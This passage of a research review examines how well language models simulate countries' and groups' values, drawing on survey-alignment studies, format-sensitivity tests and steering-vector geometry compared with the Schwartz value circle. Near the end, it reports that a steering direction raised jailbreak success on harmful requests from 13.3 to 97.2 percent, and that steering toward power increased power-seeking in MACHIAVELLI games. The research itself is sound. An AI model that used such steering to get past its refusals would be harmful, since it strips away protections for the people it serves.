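*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate* (2025) does this with the distribution of survey answers in each country, and reports that it works substantially better than the alternatives tested. *PLURAL* goes further and tries to change how a model handles open-ended dilemmas. It draws on the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live and dropped those about facts or personal habits. They then took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn each person's answers into realistic requests for advice. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, each pairing a reply that fitted the person's answers with one that took a contrasting stance.

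Converting the survey answers into generated comparisons preserved most of the differences between countries. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from with 89 percent accuracy using the original answers and 78 percent using the comparisons. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

The researchers trained a separate copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies on 900 open-ended dilemmas, such as whether to award bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini scored the replies from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's scores in GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 managers in 62 societies. GLOBE uses different people and concepts from the training survey, so a model could not do well just by memorising the training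 answers.

The average error was 15.7 percent lower than the original model's for Japan and 27.7 percent lower for India, with the other three countries in between. Mentioning the country in the prompt reduced the error by only 1.4 to 6.3 percent, which was not statistically significant. This comparison is a little weak as a test of prompting, because the prompt gave only the user's country, which a model could reasonably treat as background rather than a request to answer like a local. More surprisingly, a prompt containing the country's nine GLOBE scores, which the test itself used, often did no better than the original model, so a lack of information can't be the only obstacle.

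For India, training data based on real survey answers reduced the error by 18.1 percent, while the same number of examples based on invented personas reduced it by 7.0 percent. The gains varied across dimensions. Replies on gender equality hardly changed, perhaps because matching some countries would require views that post-training discourages.

The researchers then asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was more typical of values commonly held in their country. The judges did not know which model had written each reply. The table gives the estimated probability that a judge would pick the reply from the model trained on PLURAL.

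| Compared with | India | Japan | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| A model trained on Community Alignment | 0.62 | not tested | 0.52 |

Neither Brazilian figure was significantly above chance. The judges saw only the prompts on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the advantage on an ordinary prompt is probably smaller. They also reported what they thought people in their own country value, so their answers could reflect stereotypes. But Indians' stereotypes about Indians are still a better standard than outsiders' stereotypes.

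Training was weakest at reproducing the differences between countries. The five countries are far apart in GLOBE, but the five trained models kept only about 18 percent of that variation. A different training method, in which the model imitates the preferred replies instead of learning from comparisons, raised the figure to 30 percent. Much of the improvement from training may therefore be a shift that all five models share, away from a default that suited none of the countries. Researchers could test this by scoring the Japanese model against India's profile. If it did nearly as well as the Indian model, the training would have taught the Indian model little about India in particular.

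### Flattening and caricature

A model flattens groups when it makes them more alike than they are, and caricatures them when it exaggerates their differences. *CoMPosT*, by Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, proposed an early framework for measuring caricature in simulated people. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found clear flattening. On nearly all of the six cultural dimensions, the models' answers for every country clustered near the middle of the scale, while the countries' real scores did not.

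Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, put both errors on one scale. For each survey question they average the countries' answer distributions, giving every country equal weight. They then measure how far each country is from this average, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and take the mean over all countries and questions. Calling this mean CD, for cultural divergence, they define

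CDP = CD of the simulated answers / CD of the human answers

A result below 100 percent indicates flattening, and one above 100 percent indicates caricature. Suppose 80 percent of people in one country and 20 percent in another agree with a statement. Three hypothetical models would score as follows.

| Model's answers for the two countries | CDP | Distance from each country (total variation) |
|---|---|---|
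| 60% and 40% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 95% and 5% | 281% | 0.15 |
| 20% and 80% | 100% | 0.60 |

The last model gets a perfect score even though it reverses the countries, because CDP measures only the size of the differences. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend using CDP alongside the usual distances. The divergence also grows roughly with the square of the gap between countries, so a model that shrinks the gap to a third of its real size scores about 10 percent rather than 33.

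Chae and colleagues simulated 300 respondents per country with each of four open models, using questions from the World Values Survey (six countries) and a personality test (three countries). They described the respondents in three ways. A prompt that gave only the country where the person was born and lived produced caricature in all eight combinations of model and survey, with CDP between 184 and 501 percent, or gaps between countries roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size. Short personas expanded into fuller profiles scored 44 to 99 percent. The most detailed personas, which included beliefs, personality and lifestyle, scored 14 to 59 percent, or gaps roughly 40 to 75 percent of their real size.

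This is probably because a country label has a large effect when the model has no other information about the persona, and a small one when it appears among dozens of other details. The researchers also drew the detailed personas' attributes from the same list for every country, so a simulated Kenyan and a simulated German differed mainly in nationality. Some of the flattening is therefore due to how the personas were sampled rather than to the models.

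The detailed personas nevertheless came closest to people's answers in six of the eight combinations, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, because countries differ from one another much less than models differ from people. Chae and colleagues replaced each country's real answers with the average of all the countries. On the World Values Survey questions, the resulting error was only 9.3 percent of the typical simulation's, and smaller than that of any simulation they ran. A model that gave the same average answers for Kenya and Germany could thus beat all of them, so a low error for each country is weak evidence that a model captures anything specific to that country.

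Conversely, one simulation based on expanded personas had a CDP of 99 percent, although nine of the other 11 simulations on the same survey came closer to people's answers.

### Answers that change with the format

All of these comparisons depend on a model's answers being stable enough to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five models, now several generations old, with 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A finding that a model is closer to France than to Turkey may therefore depend on the question's format.

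Khan and colleagues also tested values indirectly, by having the models choose between versions of a job applicant's cover letter that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating again changed their preferences, significantly so on three of six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues also revisited a report that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When the model had to favour one of two countries, its choices showed a ranking. When it was also given a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison among 11 countries. They conclude that the forced choice largely produced the ranking. The neutral option may instead conceal a weak preference, since post-training teaches models to avoid offensive answers. Either way, a single question format is not enough to establish what a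 model prefers.

Steering worked poorly in their tests. With a prompt adapted from earlier research, the models' answers for 15 countries were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. A prompt optimised on half of the questions reduced this to 1.94 times. The comparison may be too harsh, because GlobalOpinionQA contains national results, not individual answers. Two national averages might be 0.50 and 0.60, but a person answering on a four-point scale must choose 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Even a real citizen's answer would usually be further from the national average than the two averages are from each other.

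Despite this instability, Khan and colleagues do not think that cultural evaluations are fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and deliberately try to break their own results. Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and option orders, and report that their findings held. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose quality checks that researchers can run before they pay for survey data in a new area. The fidelity score also helps, because a format effect that is the same before and after steering will partly cancel out. It does not help if the format changes how the model responds to the group's name, so the score should still be averaged over several formats.

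Stable results can also be wrong. In *NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026), three native speakers and three recent models labelled the attitudes in 300 Nepali comments about migration. When the models labelled comments in batches, they barely agreed with one another (0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they labelled one comment at a time, their agreement rose to 0.72, above the native speakers' 0.55. But the instructions required a label for every comment, including the 39 percent that the native speakers had judged to express no attitude to migration, so the models were agreeing about attitudes that weren't there. Letting the models abstain fixed most of the problem.

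The same researchers asked models to write with a given combination of four traits, such as opposing migration out of patriotism, and had people judge the results. The models got single traits right 59 to 77 percent of the time and whole combinations right 33 percent of the time. A model that gets each of four traits right 70 percent of the time, independently, would get all four right 24 percent of the time, so the lower score for combinations does not show that combining traits is especially hard.

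### Why correlations show more than shares

A group's values consist largely in which opinions go together, and the share of people who give each answer doesn't show this. In the toy model of group priorities, opinions go together because they depend on the same weights. Let s be the weight a person gives to security and 1 − s the weight on liberty. With the scores used earlier, support for letting police search phones is 2s − 1 and support for a night curfew is 1.5s − 0.5. Both rise with s, so people who favour the searches will tend to favour the curfew. If a law protecting anonymous protest scores +1 on liberty and −0.5 on security, support for it is 1 − 1.5s, which falls as s rises, so the same people will tend to oppose it.

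The average support for an answer depends only on people's average weights, whereas the covariance between two answers y and z is

Cov(support(y), support(z)) = Σ_i Σ_j v_i(y) · v_j(z) · Cov(w_i, w_j)

The covariance between two answers depends on which values affect both, and on which priorities tend to occur together in the same people, which is mainly what theories such as Schwartz's circle describe. Correlations are also much harder than averages to match by luck or by a general adjustment such as flattening the probabilities, because a survey of 175 questions has 175 averages but 15,225 pairs of questions.

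Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested both shares and correlations on World Values Survey questions. They steered Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, toward ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. They either named the group in the prompt or used OpinionGPT, a set of add-ons to the model, each trained on Reddit posts by members of one group. They drew 500 answers for each group and question.

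The trained add-ons did better when judged by the share of a group choosing each answer. They came closer to the group's real shares than the unsteered model did for all ten groups, and closer than prompts did for eight. Prompts often put all of a group's answers on one option, while the add-ons often produced more disagreement than the group really has.

Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to each question, then measured how strongly every pair of questions was correlated across the ten groups. They did the same with the human data and compared the two sets of correlations. They also repeated the analysis with the questions combined into 12 topics. A score of 1 means that the same pairs are correlated in the model's answers as in people's.

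| | Pairs of questions | Pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Trained add-ons | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Group named in the prompt | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Human answers with the groups shuffled | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both methods scored much closer to shuffled data than to the human ceiling, and the method that did better on shares did worse here. Williams and colleagues suggest that separate add-ons let the groups diverge, whereas prompts all use one shared model. This would fit the idea that a single value space preserves relationships that separate value systems lose, but a difference between 0.09 and 0.16 in one small model is weak evidence for it.

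The researchers drew each answer independently, so there were no simulated respondents, and the correlations are between group averages. They show whether groups that value tradition also value obedience, but not whether the same individuals do. With only ten groups, the four regional ones may account for much of the pattern. *Beyond the Mean* looks at individual respondents in a survey on COVID-19 misinformation and reports a similar weakness. The simulated answers understated how strongly people's characteristics were related to their beliefs.

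Correlations in human data are not always strong either. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions and found that, in both the human data and the models' answers, one or two of the dimensions predicted the full grouping little better than chance. A faithful model has to reproduce the absence of a correlation as well as the correlations that exist.

Some evidence supports the other side. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 3,880 Czech survey respondents, including their age, education, district, income and interest in politics. For each respondent, the models estimated the probability of voting in the 2021 election and of choosing each party. The totals were close to the official result, and the parties' predicted shares rose and fell together in patterns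 that matched the country's known political blocs. The models had probably read about the election, since their training data ran to 2023 or later, so the researchers also recorded predictions made without a profile as a baseline. Predictions for individuals were much less reliable. For example, the smallest model gave 61 percent of the respondents no chance of voting.

Party blocs are also widely discussed, so a model can learn them from news reports without inferring what voters value. Still, the result suggests that the poor correlations in Phi-3 are not inevitable. So does the finding by Rozen and colleagues that models told to hold a particular value reproduced the human correlations between values quite well. Models may capture how values relate to one another but be poor at matching priorities to named groups.

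Researchers could test this by steering the same model once with a group's name and once with a description of the priorities its members reported in a survey. Kim and colleagues found that such descriptions predicted groups' most common answers slightly better than names did. If descriptions also brought the correlations much closer to the human ones, the main problem would be what models associate with the names. If the correlations stayed near zero, the problem would be how the model represents the values themselves.

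## Directions inside the model that correspond to values

All the steering tests so far are based on a model's answers. Researchers can look for representations of values more directly in the model's internal activity, where many concepts seem to correspond to directions. If the model organises values as people do, the directions for different values should be arranged as they are in the Schwartz circle.

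### Extracting a direction and adding it

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. After each layer, the model holds a list of several thousand numbers for the token, and these lists are its internal activity. Each layer updates the list by adding to its numbers, and the final list determines the probability of each possible next token. One can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so the difference between two lists is a direction in that space.

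To find a direction for security, a researcher records the activity at one layer while the model reads texts that express security and texts that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activity when the value is expressed − average activity when it is not

Suppose a layer's activity consisted of only two numbers. Texts that express security produce (3, 2) on average and other texts produce (1, 1), so the difference, v, is (2, 1). Suppose also that when someone asks the model whether it supports a night curfew, the later layers use only the first number, x, and the log-odds of a yes are x − 2. A prompt that produces the activity (1.5, 0.5) gives log-odds of −0.5, or a 38 percent chance of a yes. Adding v changes the activity to (3.5, 1.5), which raises the log-odds to 1.5 and the chance of a yes to 82 percent.

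Steering is less dependable in practice. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered an older Llama model on 36 kinds of behaviour. Steering had the intended effect on average, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the test prompts, and that share ranged from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behaviour. It worked best when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, so only some behaviours seem to have a clear direction in that model.

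### What the Schwartz circle predicts

Schwartz's theory originally had ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A later version divides them into 19. In the questionnaire for this version, people read 57 short descriptions of a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to have a good time, and rate how similar they are to each one. Researchers then draw a map that places two values close together if the same people tend to rate both highly. The values form a rough circle on this map, as Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*. Achievement is close to power, while conformity is opposite self-direction and correlates negatively with it.

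The circle gives a test because a researcher can extract a direction for each value separately and then compare them. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If the model's directions follow the circle, compatible values should have similar directions and conflicting values should have opposed ones.

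Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, ran this test with 20 values, adding objectivity to the 19. Twenty values around a circle are 18 degrees apart, so the predicted similarity of two values k steps apart is

T = cos(k × 18°)

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for values directly opposite.

### How *Steering Geometry* tested the prediction

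The researchers built 26,428 items, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and a contrasting answer meant to be neutral about it. About 97 percent come from a collection of arguments in which crowdworkers had marked the values. The original argument served as the answer that expresses the value, and a language model wrote the contrasting one. In a manual check of 100 items, 89 percent of the generated answers were acceptable. The main experiments used 200 items per value, with a tenth held back for testing.

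Before comparing the 20 directions, the researchers subtracted the average direction from each one, which can change the similarities greatly. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a similarity of 0.8, but subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The shared part that is removed may have nothing to do with particular values. Here it probably includes the difference between human and machine writing, since that difference runs through nearly all the items. After the subtraction, however, a negative similarity may only mean that two directions are less alike than the average pair.

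Twenty directions make 190 pairs. The researchers ranked the pairs by measured similarity and by predicted similarity, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. They did this for seven steering methods on the open model Qwen3.5-9B. Four of the methods start from differences in activity between the two sets of answers, and the other three adjust the direction until the model prefers the desired answer. The last column gives the average percentage-point increase in how often the steered base model chose the answer that expressed the value.

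| Method | Correlation, base model | Correlation, instruction-tuned | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| *From differences in activity* | | | |
| SAS (difference between sparse features) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| CAA (difference between averages) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer (rotation) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer (curved path) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
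| *Optimised for output* | | | |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

The best result, 0.51, is clearly above the figure for unsteered activity, but the circle explains only about a quarter of the variation in the ranking (0.51²). A perfect match was unlikely because human questionnaire data fit the circle only approximately. A coarser test, based on a different theory that divides six moral foundations into two families, also separated the two kinds of method.

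Larger models fit the circle better. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 as Qwen3.5 grew from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.13 to 0.41 as Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 12 billion. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this if better predictors settle on the same summary of human values. Small differences between models mean little, though, because the paper reports both 0.37 and 0.50 for CAA on the same Llama model.

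Instruction tuning lowered the correlation for every method. This fits the survey results, where post-training moved models' answers away from people's, but the finding comes from one pair of models. In another instruction-tuned model, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, still recovered the circle's four broad groups of values fairly well, using the directions that prompted and unprompted values share.

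### Could the data have produced the circle?

Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with different items and with every question and answer paraphrased. The correlations for CAA hardly changed (0.44 and 0.46), so neither the choice of items nor their exact wording explains the result.

Overlap between the items is a bigger worry. The collection has 9,324 arguments but supplied 25,517 items, so many arguments are examples of several values. If crowdworkers often marked the same argument for both security and conformity, the directions for those two values come partly from the same texts and will be similar whatever the model represents. When the researchers used a set in which about half the items had only one value marked, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA and from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation for CAA fell only from 0.50 to 0.43.

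The researchers point out that the figure for unsteered activity also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12 in Qwen, and suggest that the new sample was different. But that baseline averages activity over the same texts, so overlap would have inflated it too. The overlap therefore probably accounts for some of the circle in the main result. The rest is still well above zero, although half the items in this check could still have had several labels.

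The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹³, also overstate the certainty. They are calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, but all of them come from 20 directions. A better check would be to shuffle the values around the circle many times and count how often a shuffled circle fits as well as the real one. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which uses the circle to help detect values in text, compares it with a shuffled circle and with distances based on how often two values are marked in the same text. The second comparison would be especially useful here, because it would show whether the theory predicts the directions any better than this overlap in labels does.

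### Why successful steering proves little about structure

On the Qwen base model, OPT scored slightly higher than SphericalSteer on steering (9.6 points against 9.4), but its directions had a correlation of 0.11 with the circle of human values, compared with 0.40 for SphericalSteer. About 20 test items per value are too few to tell which method steers better. Still, one method's directions may steer about as well as another's without being arranged like human values.

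In the two-number example, the later layers did not use the second number, so adding (2, 1), (2, 0) or (2, −5) would have raised the chance of a yes to the same 82 percent. Yet (2, 1) and (2, −5) are almost perpendicular. A method that looks only at the output gives no basis for choosing among these vectors, and if it picks an arbitrary one for each value, the similarities between its directions will be arbitrary too.

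Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove a general version of this point in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. If the output is insensitive to some direction in the activity, adding any amount of that direction to a steering vector does not change its effect, to a first approximation, so infinitely many vectors work equally well. The proof covers small changes in activity, and the approximation may fail for larger ones.

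They also extracted vectors for traits such as politeness in two ways. The vectors had similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but their effects on the models' replies differed only slightly. The two steered versions of a model would also resemble each other if neither vector did much, which weakens this evidence. Braun and colleagues avoid this problem, since all of their vectors had a positive effect on average. When they changed only the format of the prompts used for extraction, the vectors had similarities as low as 0.07 and still steered about equally well.

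Steering success and structure were harder to separate on Llama 3.1 8B, where the methods that steered best also had well-arranged directions. SAS, CAA and SphericalSteer gained 18 to 20 points, while the three methods optimised for output gained 6 to 8. ODESteer gained 7, with a correlation of 0.31. Steering success is therefore some evidence of structure, but not proof.

A model may have the circular structure even if the directions found in it are disordered. OPT and CAA steered the same Qwen model, but only CAA's directions revealed much of the circle.

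### Does steering one value lift its neighbours?

If the directions are well arranged, steering toward one value should also change others in predictable ways. Steering toward security, for example, should make a model favour conformity more and self-direction less. Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward each value in turn and measured the change in each of the other 19, for 380 combinations in all. They then subtracted the average effect of steering toward each value and the average change in each value measured, because some directions have stronger effects and some values shift more easily.

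For the four methods based on differences in activity, side effects tended to decline with distance around the circle. The rank correlation between closeness and average side effect ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and from 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. For the methods optimised for output, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and was negative in Llama. Each correlation is based on only ten averages, one for each distance, and does not measure how large the side effects were.

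The paper concludes that steering suppresses opposing values, but this is hard to tell because the average change is subtracted from each score. Suppose steering toward security raised the score for conformity by 8 points and for self-direction by 2, when the average rise was 5. After the subtraction, the effects are +3 and −3, although both scores went up. Overlap could also affect this test if an argument marked with two values was used to extract the direction for one and then to test the other.

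The researchers also tested whether a method's fit to the circle predicts orderly side effects better than its success at steering the target value does. Across 14 combinations of method and model, the correlations on their main measure were 0.84 for fit and 0.78 for steering success. That difference is too small to matter with 14 cases, although the gap was wider on a second measure. The side effects themselves are more persuasive, direct evidence. Their order differs between the two kinds of method in both models, and this finding doesn't depend on comparing the directions themselves.

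### Security and self-direction

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds a less orderly arrangement. It extracts directions for Schwartz's ten original values from Llama 2 by training a probe to separate texts that express a value from texts that express its opposite, then using the probe's weights as the direction.

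They first asked GPT-4o simply for texts about security, but words such as "digital" and "financial" were common in those texts and rare in the contrasting ones. A probe could therefore detect the topic instead of the value. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each text so that the characters acted on the opposite value while the scenario and sentence structure stayed the same. This raised the number of words shared between the two sets' 25 most frequent words from three to 17.

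Values in the same broad group had similar directions, as the theory predicts. But security and self-direction, which the theory places in conflict, also had similar directions. Jin and colleagues conclude that language models don't replicate the human value system and represent some values in ways that conflict with how people understand them.

The method of comparison may explain some of this. Jin and colleagues describe comparing the directions as they were, whereas Abootorabi and colleagues first subtracted the average. If all ten directions share a component, perhaps because every text with a value shows someone acting with a clear purpose, even conflicting values will look alike. Subtracting the average from Jin and colleagues' directions would easily test this. Other possible explanations are that the model is older and that a probe's weights need not point the same way as a difference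 between averages.

Steering worked despite the similarity. Three people judged that 79 to 87 percent of the steered replies put the target value first, compared with 30 to 43 percent when a prompt asked the model to play someone with that value. These directions, too, steer well without following the circle closely.

### Abstract and concrete judgments in BACH-V

In *BACH-V*, steering shifted concrete judgments but not judgments of abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that abstract values are stable anchors. The ten values they used, which include patriotism, curiosity and courage, don't come from Schwartz's circle of values.

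A simpler possible explanation is the choice of test items. The model already rated almost every abstract description as clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant to the value, whereas the researchers had removed items with ratings that certain from the concrete tests. A push that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises 99 percent only to 99.6 percent. The same push could therefore have a large effect on the concrete items and a barely noticeable one on the abstract items.

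Zhang and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that abstract values lie in "safe regions" where steering has almost no effect. Reporting the changes in log-odds, or writing abstract descriptions on which the model's answers are borderline, would help decide between the explanations. Until someone does this, the result is good evidence that the directions affect concrete judgments but weak evidence that abstract values are fixed.

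### Do the best directions for reading and steering coincide?

*BACH-V* and Jin and colleagues both steer with directions from probes. This assumes that the best direction for decoding a value is also a good one for changing it. The assumption links two of the four senses of "represents", that a value can be decoded and that it has a causal effect.

Even in the two-number example, a direction that separates the texts well can have little effect on the output. Suppose the two numbers vary independently among texts of the same kind, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 0.25. The best linear probe divides each component of v by its variance, which turns (2, 1) into (0.5, 4). This gives the second number more weight because it separates the texts more reliably. But the output depends on the first number, so adding v raises the log-odds of a yes by 2, while a push of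 the same length along the probe's direction raises them by only 0.28.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this difference in three instruction-tuned models. They tested a series of directions, from one close to the best probe to the plain difference between averages. For a fair comparison, they matched how much each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the results may not apply to values.

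In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction had only 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference between averages, but for sentiment it steered about equally well. So the two kinds of direction overlap, sometimes a great deal, but a researcher can't assume that one can replace the other.

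Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using a map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the receiving model's own above-chance performance, while the transferred steering directions kept 44 to 93 percent of its own steering effect. Probes thus tended to transfer better than steering directions, which matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because models might recognise a concept in the same way but use it differently. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance, and the map itself may have caused some of the loss.

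### Is the circle just something the models have read?

The earlier objection that models could have learned the circle from psychology papers applies here too. A broader version is that the circle follows from what words mean. Obeying rules and respecting tradition are similar ideas, so texts about them should produce similar activity even in a model that has learned nothing about which people hold both values.

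Pellert and colleagues provide good support for this broader objection. They used embedding models, which turn a text into a vector that represents its meaning, on the 57 portraits in Schwartz's questionnaire. No model answered the questionnaire or imitated a person. After the researchers subtracted the average vector of all the portraits, the similarities between the vectors accounted for 55 percent of the variance in the similarities between values in human data from 49 countries. The wording of the portraits is therefore enough to recover much of the circle. But embedding models learn from large amounts of text, which may include text about the theory, and this experiment can't separate the effect of that text from the effect of the portraits' meaning.

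*Steering Geometry* makes it less likely that models are simply reciting the theory, because most of its directions come from arguments about public questions rather than descriptions of the theory. A model could recite the circle perfectly without arranging its activity this way when it reads an argument about policing. The improvement with size doesn't help show whether models are reciting, since larger models also remember more psychology.

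The objection from meaning is harder to answer. In the toy model of group priorities, the human circle describes how much weight people give to values, but directions extracted from arguments could reflect only how similar the arguments are. These two patterns would often match, since people who care about one kind of order have reasons to care about another. Even so, a model could have the right directions and still be wrong about who holds which values.

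To tell whether a model's directions for two values reflect people's priorities or only the meanings of the words, researchers need a population whose values don't follow the usual pattern, such as a country where people who value tradition are no more likely than others to value security. They could extract the directions for tradition and security while the model answers as someone from that country, and again while it answers as someone from a typical one. If the two directions were further apart for the unusual country, the model would be representing something about its people. If they were equally close for both countries, the model might only be representing what the words mean, or it might store its knowledge of each population's priorities outside these directions.

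## What happens inside a model asked to express someone's values

The directions in *Steering Geometry* came from texts that a model read. A model also expresses values in its own replies, sometimes because a prompt tells it to and sometimes unprompted. If prompted and unprompted expression rely on the same internal activity, steering tests provide some evidence about the model's default behaviour, which matters for the fourth premise. If prompts work through separate mechanisms, a model could express a value very well on request but not use it otherwise.

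### Two directions for each value

Han and colleagues compared the two cases directly. They collected 26,334 opening messages that real users had sent to chatbots and that related to Schwartz's ten values. They mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 (7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters), with further checks on four models of up to 32 billion. Each model answered both with an empty system prompt (the chatbot's standing instructions) and with one that told it to value stimulation, for example, and defined the term. The researchers used 500 versions of these prompts for each value so that no single wording would dominate.

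GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies into those that expressed the value and those that didn't, agreeing with human annotators 91.5 percent of the time. The difference in average activity between the two sets gave an unprompted and a prompted direction for each value. These directions may partly reflect what users asked about. In the paper's example for achievement, the reply that expresses the value answers a question about getting a higher salary, while the other reply answers a question about no longer measuring self-worth by productivity.

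Han and colleagues then separated what the two directions share from what is unique to each. Suppose the unprompted direction for security is (2, 1) and the prompted one is (2, −1). Both have the same first number, so the shared direction is (1, 0). The unique part points towards (0, 1) for the unprompted direction and (0, −1) for the prompted one. In a separate test, they removed from each direction the part that lay along the other, which in this example leaves (0.8, 1.6) and (0.8, −1.6).

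They then added the directions to the activity of the larger Qwen2.5 model while it answered Schwartz's questionnaire. The table shows the average change in its scores across ten values and five languages.

| Direction added | Multiple choice (six-point scale) | Free-form answers (scored 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
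| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Removing the overlap between the prompted and unprompted directions halved the effect of each in free-form answers. In multiple choice, the prompted direction kept most of its effect, while the unprompted direction lost most of its effect. The extra strength of prompts may therefore depend on the test format.

All the directions came from English replies, but the full directions also raised multiple-choice scores in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, by 1.29 to 2.71 points, so they can't just be tracking English words. The smallest model's directions, however, raised scores in English but lowered them in most of the other languages.

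The shared parts of the ten directions partly reproduced the Schwartz circle. Two dimensions explained 72.5 percent of the variance among them, which means that they lie close to a flat plane but could be in any order on it. Han and colleagues therefore compared their positions with the theoretical circle. The fit had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four broad groups of values and was statistically significant for the ten separate values. The parts that differed between prompted and unprompted directions did not form a circle. The resemblance to human values in these models thus lies mostly in what prompted and unprompted expression have in common, which gives some support to the fourth premise.

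Some evidence about conduct comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that offer chances to gain power or behave unethically. Adding the unprompted direction for power raised Qwen's power-seeking score by 6.6 percent and its score for ethical violations by 9.0 percent. Adding the unprompted direction for benevolence lowered the two scores by 3.2 and 9.8 percent. These directions can evidently influence the model's choices, but this doesn't establish that the model relies on them when nothing is added.

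### Obedience and variety

Subtracting the unprompted direction for a value from the prompted one leaves what the prompt adds. These differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476 across the ten values, so a large part of what a prompt adds is the same whether the value is power or benevolence. Han and colleagues suspected that this common part makes a model more likely to follow its system prompt.

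The researchers tested this with harmful requests, accompanied by system prompts that encouraged the model to comply. On one standard set of requests, adding the common part raised the attack success rate from 13.3 to 97.2 percent for Llama and from 27.0 to 89.0 percent for Qwen. The researchers note that the models may have become less inclined to refuse rather than more obedient. But adding the common part also helped the models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations, where refusal isn't an issue. It barely helped with strict formatting rules that seemed to be beyond the models' abilities.

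When a system prompt tells a model to value security, the replies that express security are also the ones that follow the instruction, so the prompted direction was likely to reflect some instruction-following. The method did not guarantee that the effect would extend to unrelated tasks. If the effect is general, a model's score on a prompted steering test depends partly on how readily the model follows instructions, and a low score is even weaker evidence that it doesn't represent the value.

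The unprompted directions produced more varied replies than the prompted ones, with 36.2 percent of two-word sequences distinct compared with 34.2 percent. The gap widened to 40.2 against 20.3 percent after the researchers removed the overlap between the two directions. But what remained of the unprompted direction hardly changed the model's values in English, and such a weak effect would naturally leave the replies varied.

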